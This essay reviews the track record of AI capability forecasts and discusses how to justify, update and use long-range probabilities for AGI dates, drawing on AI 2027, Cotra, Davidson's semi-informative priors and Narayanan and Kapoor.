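Todd's main explanation is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd also misread low benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny when it's about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

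LEAP's forecasts for time horizons suggest that forecasters were still making the first of these mistakes well into 2026. On April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be at the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining eight months, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is METR's original estimate from 2025. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 7.5 hours.

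METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, while the survey was still open. Todd dates the three-hour horizon to April, so within weeks AI had nearly reached the level the panel had forecast for December.

This comparison covers only a few measures, and most of them test work that a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. Revenue is the main exception, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

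### Forecasts that were too early

Predictions that attract the most attention have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known claims by September. One came true, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
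- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code by the end of 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Five claims are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate, especially since the site picks "the loudest public predictions". The predictions also missed by very different amounts. Coding agents spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, so Altman may have been off by months, while Hinton's deadline passed five years ago.

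The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, publishes predictions for the following year. Its *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among those made from 2018 to 2024. These predictions had no probabilities attached, so nobody can check their calibration. A 53% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had a 90% chance.

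Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have mostly been accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated progress on FrontierMath by three years and still been right about jobs.

Forecasts of human-level AI have a longer history of failure, going back to Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would do any human work within 20 years. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions. They found that experts disagreed widely and that their predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction, regardless of when it was made, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

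Critics of expert surveys still cite this finding. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres as saying that such polls "don't have a good track record", and reports the 2012 result as showing that experts were no more accurate than the public. This overstates the result. Because human-level AI hadn't arrived, Armstrong and Sotala could identify predictions that had failed but couldn't tell which of the remaining ones were close. Experts in the 2022 tournament clearly beat the public on short-term questions, but that doesn't show they are better at predicting dates decades away.

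### Scoring a whole scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later, so events could move more slowly than the scenario without contradicting their probabilities.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The project averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Weighting each prediction equally would have given 75%.

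The individual results varied a great deal:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

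By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from their removal of the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which included SWE-bench, one of the slowest measures. They also recorded clear misses. China had not brought its AI projects together as the scenario described, and American companies' security was weaker than predicted. Their largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although they suspect they chose a poor measure of it.

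*AI 2027 Tracker (2026)*, an outside review, was similarly favorable. In April it classified 53 predictions, rating 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track and only 4 as behind. But 10 of the 27 were only "on track", and the other 22 predictions were still emerging or not yet testable.

The most important measure, the speed-up that AI gives to software research, has moved the most. In February, it was far behind the scenario. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that the low score came mainly from a lower estimate of the initial speed-up. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's review of Anthropic that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Neither assessment is secure, because METR's estimate is very uncertain and the project had revised its own figures before.

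The project uses these grades to adjust its dates. AI 2027 places full automation of coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, until December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. This calculation assumes that the scenario has the order of events right and that the pace so far will continue. In February, the project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved its date for full automation of coding to mid-2028.

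### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year in five areas. For each area, she named one task with about an 80% chance and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026), her blog, gives the results as of August 13:

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice: not done |
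| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival: not done |
| Making games | A simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | A first-rate ten-hour text adventure: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

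If Cotra was well calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. By mid-August, AI had done two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. Her record is good so far, though she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She scored the tasks with the help of two AI models, whose scores sometimes differed.

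Her numerical forecasts for the end of 2026 were much too low on one measure of general progress and roughly right on another. She expected a 50% time horizon of 24 hours and a score of 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. By November, the time horizon was about 40 hours, and GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 on the index.

A year earlier, Cotra had made the opposite mistake on benchmarks. Her forecasts for 2025, scored on Planned Obsolescence, were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Other participants in the same forecasting survey made both errors. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

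### Should every date move earlier?

The recent misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than their number suggests, because many of them have the same cause. The superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of these, or about 1 in 32,000. But the same advances in language models raised all the scores. If one advance could produce all four results together, their joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four, which would still make this a bad miss.

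An invented example shows how this affects a long-range forecast. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is on a fast path, which would give AGI an 80% chance by 2035, and a 70% chance that it is on a slow path, which would give AGI a 20% chance. The overall probability is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. AI then does surprisingly well on a benchmark, a result four times as likely on the fast path. The forecaster's probability for the fast path rises to

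(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7) ≈ 63%,

and the probability of AGI by 2035 rises to about 58%. If the forecaster treats four such results as independent, it jumps to 79%. If the results all came from one advance, 58% is closer to the right answer. In either case the date should move earlier, and the open question is by how much.

How much a forecast should change in response to past errors also depends on the milestone. AI beat the forecasts by decades in mathematics but missed them in laundry folding, and HLMI requires both. If robotics is the last obstacle, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should hardly change the forecast date for HLMI. It should change the date for the Automated Coder much more, because computers can check results in programming, as they can in mathematics.

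Cotra says she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. She therefore doesn't raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones, such as full automation of AI research, just because the smaller ones came early.

Forecasters may also have reason to move some later dates by more than the misses alone suggest. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* points out that when AI turns out to be more useful for research than expected, it is closer to later milestones and will also help researchers reach them faster. If coding agents arrive a year early and speed up the remaining research, the next milestone could arrive more than a year early. The scored forecasts provide almost no evidence on how strong this effect is.

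Forecasters should also check whether a date already accounts for AI having progressed faster than expected. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 for HLMI predates nearly all the misses described here, so there is a good case for moving it earlier. The AI Futures Project revised its dates three times in 2026 in response to new results, so moving them again because AI beat the 2025 forecasts would count the same evidence twice. LEAP's median of 2050 for AGI is harder to judge. Panelists gave it in the spring of 2026, when they knew they had underestimated AI before, but they underestimated the time horizon again in the same survey.

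## Can a probability for a date decades away be justified?

Scoring old forecasts can show which way a forecaster tends to err, but it cannot show that there were ever good grounds for an estimate like 50% by 2047. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has good grounds for a related estimate, the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

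Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to cite similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can do this because thousands of similar drivers have had accidents. The second is to cite a tested theory, as an astronomer can because physics links an asteroid's size to the damage it would do. A forecaster with neither can cite a record of success on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor find none of the three for extinction by AI. Someone who had called many elections correctly would deserve no special trust if they then announced that aliens would land within a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of a good forecaster who gives a probability of extinction.

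### From extinction to capability dates

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their objection is weaker for AI milestones. They call milestone forecasts "more achievable and meaningful", because milestones arrive fairly often and a person who has dated several correctly has shown relevant skill. One of their arguments concerns only very small probabilities, so it is a serious problem for estimates of rare disasters but doesn't apply to most capability dates, such as a 50% chance by 2047. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never states less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which forecaster is better.

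The objection applies more strongly to broader milestones. A forecast for laundry folding can draw on dozens of other single tasks that AI has or hasn't learned to do, but machines have never taken over every kind of work. Scaling laws link computation to errors in predicting text, but no tested theory links it to the share of human work that AI can do. Forecasters have track records over months and a few years, not decades. Estimates for broad milestones also vary nearly as much as those for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a high extinction estimate from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament was at least 100 times a low one from the superforecasters. In the pooled analysis of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

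A stricter definition makes a forecast easier to score, but often less interesting. The combined forecast of more than 1,300 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, because the question only required AI to do well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They didn't think the forecast mattered much for policy, since exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers.

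Some replies to Narayanan and Kapoor defend probabilities in general. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which any event can have a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that unique events can have probabilities, but they doubt that anyone has good evidence for these particular ones. Hickman, who works at Metaculus, argues more practically in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that stated probabilities let others track who is consistently right about AI progress. This is true of next year's milestones, but it doesn't help anyone choose today between forecasts for 2050.

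An unprecedented event can still belong to a broader class. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had left it before, but countries had withdrawn from international agreements, and negotiations had often failed. Forecasters can try the same approach with AGI.

### A starting point from 64 years of failure

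In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) looked for broader classes in the history of research. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since heard only how much effort was going into it and that AGI hadn't arrived. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

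The method extends the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from only the number of times it has risen. The method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Laplace's version starts with an estimate of one half and lowers it after every failure. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

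Starting with a one-half chance of success in the first trial makes no sense for AGI. With yearly trials, it implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years of research, and with monthly trials, 99%. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If that is 1/*N*, then after *n* years without success, the estimated chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*).

Take a first-year chance of 1 in 300, Davidson's central choice. After 64 failures, the chance of failing again is 363/364 in 2021, 364/365 in 2022, and so on up to 378/379 in 2036. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of success by the end of 2036 is

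1 − 363/379 = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%.

A first-year chance of 1 in 300 means even odds of AGI within 299 years of the start, or by 2255. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other hard problems. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build took a median of 75 years, although the list includes only successes. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson considers all these comparisons weak, and the answer depends heavily on them:

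| First-year chance | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |

The estimate also depends on how a trial is defined. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI, the central estimate rises from 4% to 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, the estimate is 15%. Both quantities were growing fast, so more trials fit into the same 16 years. Davidson gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

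A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's explanation of the model, called the method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. Davidson argues in his report that the trials needn't be real. They are a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might take, and the results come mainly from the chosen inputs. This answers the complaint about trials, but not the one that the first-year chance is a guess.

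### Why newer evidence counts for more

Davidson's report acknowledges that its figures leave out all evidence of how close AI is to AGI. If 2026 ends without AGI, the yearly version will include six more years without AGI, and its probability of AGI by 2036 will fall from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. Yet during those six years, AI learned to do week-long software projects and, in November 2026, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

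Some of the inputs are also out of date. In the version based on computation, Davidson's "conservative" case had the largest training run costing $100 million by 2036. Sarma and colleagues report that the leading runs already cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The rate used in the comparison with mathematics is even more outdated. At 1 in 170 a year, a set of 100 conjectures would produce a solution about every 20 months, but 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in six months of 2026. The old rate was for human mathematicians and stopped applying when AI began to do the work.

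A forecaster can still use Davidson's estimate as a starting point and update it. The next table shows the updated probability of AGI by 2036 if the progress since 2021 is 10 or 100 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

| Starting probability | Evidence 10 times as likely | Evidence 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 8% | 47% | 90% |
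| 18% | 69% | 96% |

Even a factor of 10 moves the central estimate further than the whole width of Davidson's range. Later evidence should therefore outweigh the starting figure, unless the progress is only weak evidence about AGI. But nobody can calculate the factor, because it depends on how much we can infer about the rest of human work from a proof or a finished software project. Davidson meant his method to avoid that sort of judgment.

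### When several methods agree

Agreement between several methods might be convincing even if no single method is. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AGI forecasting for the policy research organization RAND, found that expert surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing had all moved towards earlier dates. They describe the methods as independent, so they consider the shared direction stronger evidence.

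The methods are less independent than this suggests. LEAP's panelists forecast METR's time horizons as well as AGI, the AI Futures Project builds those horizons into its model, and forecasters on Metaculus can read both. Davidson checked the version based on computation against biological estimates and found the results broadly similar, but the brain figures came from Carlsmith and the computing prices from Cotra, both colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Spending by technology companies, more than $300 billion a year, may not be separate evidence either. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most often make the boldest forecasts, and that some may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind.

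The cost of this overlap can be calculated. Suppose *k* methods each have a typical error of *s* years, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same. The typical error of the average is then

*s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*).

Averaging three methods that are each typically wrong by 10 years cuts the error to 5.8 years if their errors are unrelated, but only to 9.3 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The true correlation is unknown, but methods that draw on the same charts will tend to be wrong together. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from measures that could fail for different reasons, such as test results and companies' records of real work. On present evidence, these two measures give different estimates of how fast AI is improving.

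Sarma and colleagues recognize much of this, warning that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". They also find that forecasting models usually come from a single person or team, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. Their own review isn't a fully independent check either, because language models drafted most of its text, partly from what they had learned in training, while the researchers directed and checked the work.

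Forecasters would still disagree about when AGI will arrive even if they shared a definition of it. According to the RAND review, people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. A major cause is disagreement over whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough. People who think so tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s. Among those who think a new approach is needed, the more skeptical expect it in the 2050s or later.

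Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that chips improved at a steady rate became a target for the industry, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may attract money and talent that speed up its development, or alarm governments into slowing it down. Whether a forecast comes true may therefore depend partly on how people respond to it.

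### Forecasts over decades in other fields

Other fields might at least show whether people can forecast decades ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, went through old forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without saying what would count as one. Others were perfectly clear, such as a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. (It reached about 6.1 billion.)

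Even clear forecasts rarely came with a stated confidence, so Muehlhauser couldn't check their calibration. Few could be compared with a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, and without that comparison a forecaster can be right very often just by choosing easy questions. Many forecasts were apparently made with no plan to check them. The lack of a good record is therefore partly due to poor testing, and doesn't show that long-range forecasting is impossible.

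*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports something closer to a proper test. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, the researchers could score the answers.

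Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders. Accuracy also fell faster with distance on topics where expertise hadn't helped over shorter periods. If the same holds for AI, experts' short-range record would give some indication of how far ahead they can forecast. But the researchers deliberately chose things that seldom change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. AI capability changes quickly, so the results probably overstate how accurately people can forecast it. Tetlock and colleagues also list small samples, a flawed probability scale and rushed participants among the study's weaknesses.

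The scores also depended on how near misses turned out. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred. We can observe only one course of history, so a few long-range outcomes can make a good forecaster look bad.

Forecasters can check whether their probabilities are consistent with each other before the forecast date arrives. If a risk is 1% every year, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%. The combined HLMI forecast from 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027, about four years away. Repeating that chance over six four-year periods gives 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, by 2047, close to the survey's figure of 50%. The forecast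 is therefore close to a steady chance of a little under 3% a year. That is coherent, but someone with no idea how far along the field was might draw roughly the same curve.

### Ranges, scenarios and triggers

Forecasters who distrust a single number can give a range of dates, but the range needs a probability too. If a forecaster says only "2030 to 2060", nobody can tell whether AGI arriving in 2065 would be a mild surprise or a serious failure of the forecast.

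Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios. They compare this to defense planning, where governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. For AI, planners would start with measures that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favor policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

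Scenarios draw attention to consequences that a median year leaves out, but planners still have to judge likelihood. Governments plan for a war over Taiwan and not for an alien landing because they consider only the war plausible. "Plausible" here roughly means that the probability is above some unstated level. Sarma and colleagues also want planners to cover several outcomes, but a planner with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each, which depends partly on how likely each one is.

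Planners could also agree in advance on what would make them revise their assumptions. The RAND review suggests two triggers: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close. METR's 50% time horizon is about one work week, and at the recent pace it would reach four weeks by the summer of 2027. But the trigger doesn't specify a success rate, and requiring 80% would delay it.

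Sarma and colleagues don't want such events to trigger a policy automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and that none of them alone led to a dramatic policy change. People also argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. Committing to review the evidence is easier to keep to than committing to a particular response, but it is also easier to satisfy without changing anything.

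### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

People who refuse to give a probability still have to act, and their choices make sense only if the probability is within a certain range. Suppose a government can spend $100 million on a retraining program that would save $500 million if AI takes over most office work by 2040, and nothing otherwise. The program is worth its cost if the chance is above 100/500, or 20%. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower.

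This is also why a rough probability can be enough. A researcher commenting on AI critic Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out which probabilities would change a decision. An official who thinks the chance is between 30% and 70% can approve the program without narrowing the range. If the program cost $250 million, the threshold for approval would be 50%, and that range would not be enough to decide. The official could then pay for better evidence or begin with a smaller program that is easy to cancel.

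The probability implied by a decision is what someone would have to believe for the choice to make sense, but that belief may not be justified by evidence. The same is true of a decision to do nothing. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restricting AI would be a mistake. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, arguing that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

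Narayanan and Kapoor base their standard of justification on a principle about government, so the standard depends on how a forecast is used. They accept that companies may find even speculative forecasts helpful, and that preparing for economic disruption requires less justification than restricting AI. By their standard, an uncertain 40% chance of AGI by 2040 could be enough to justify funding retraining but not banning a technology.
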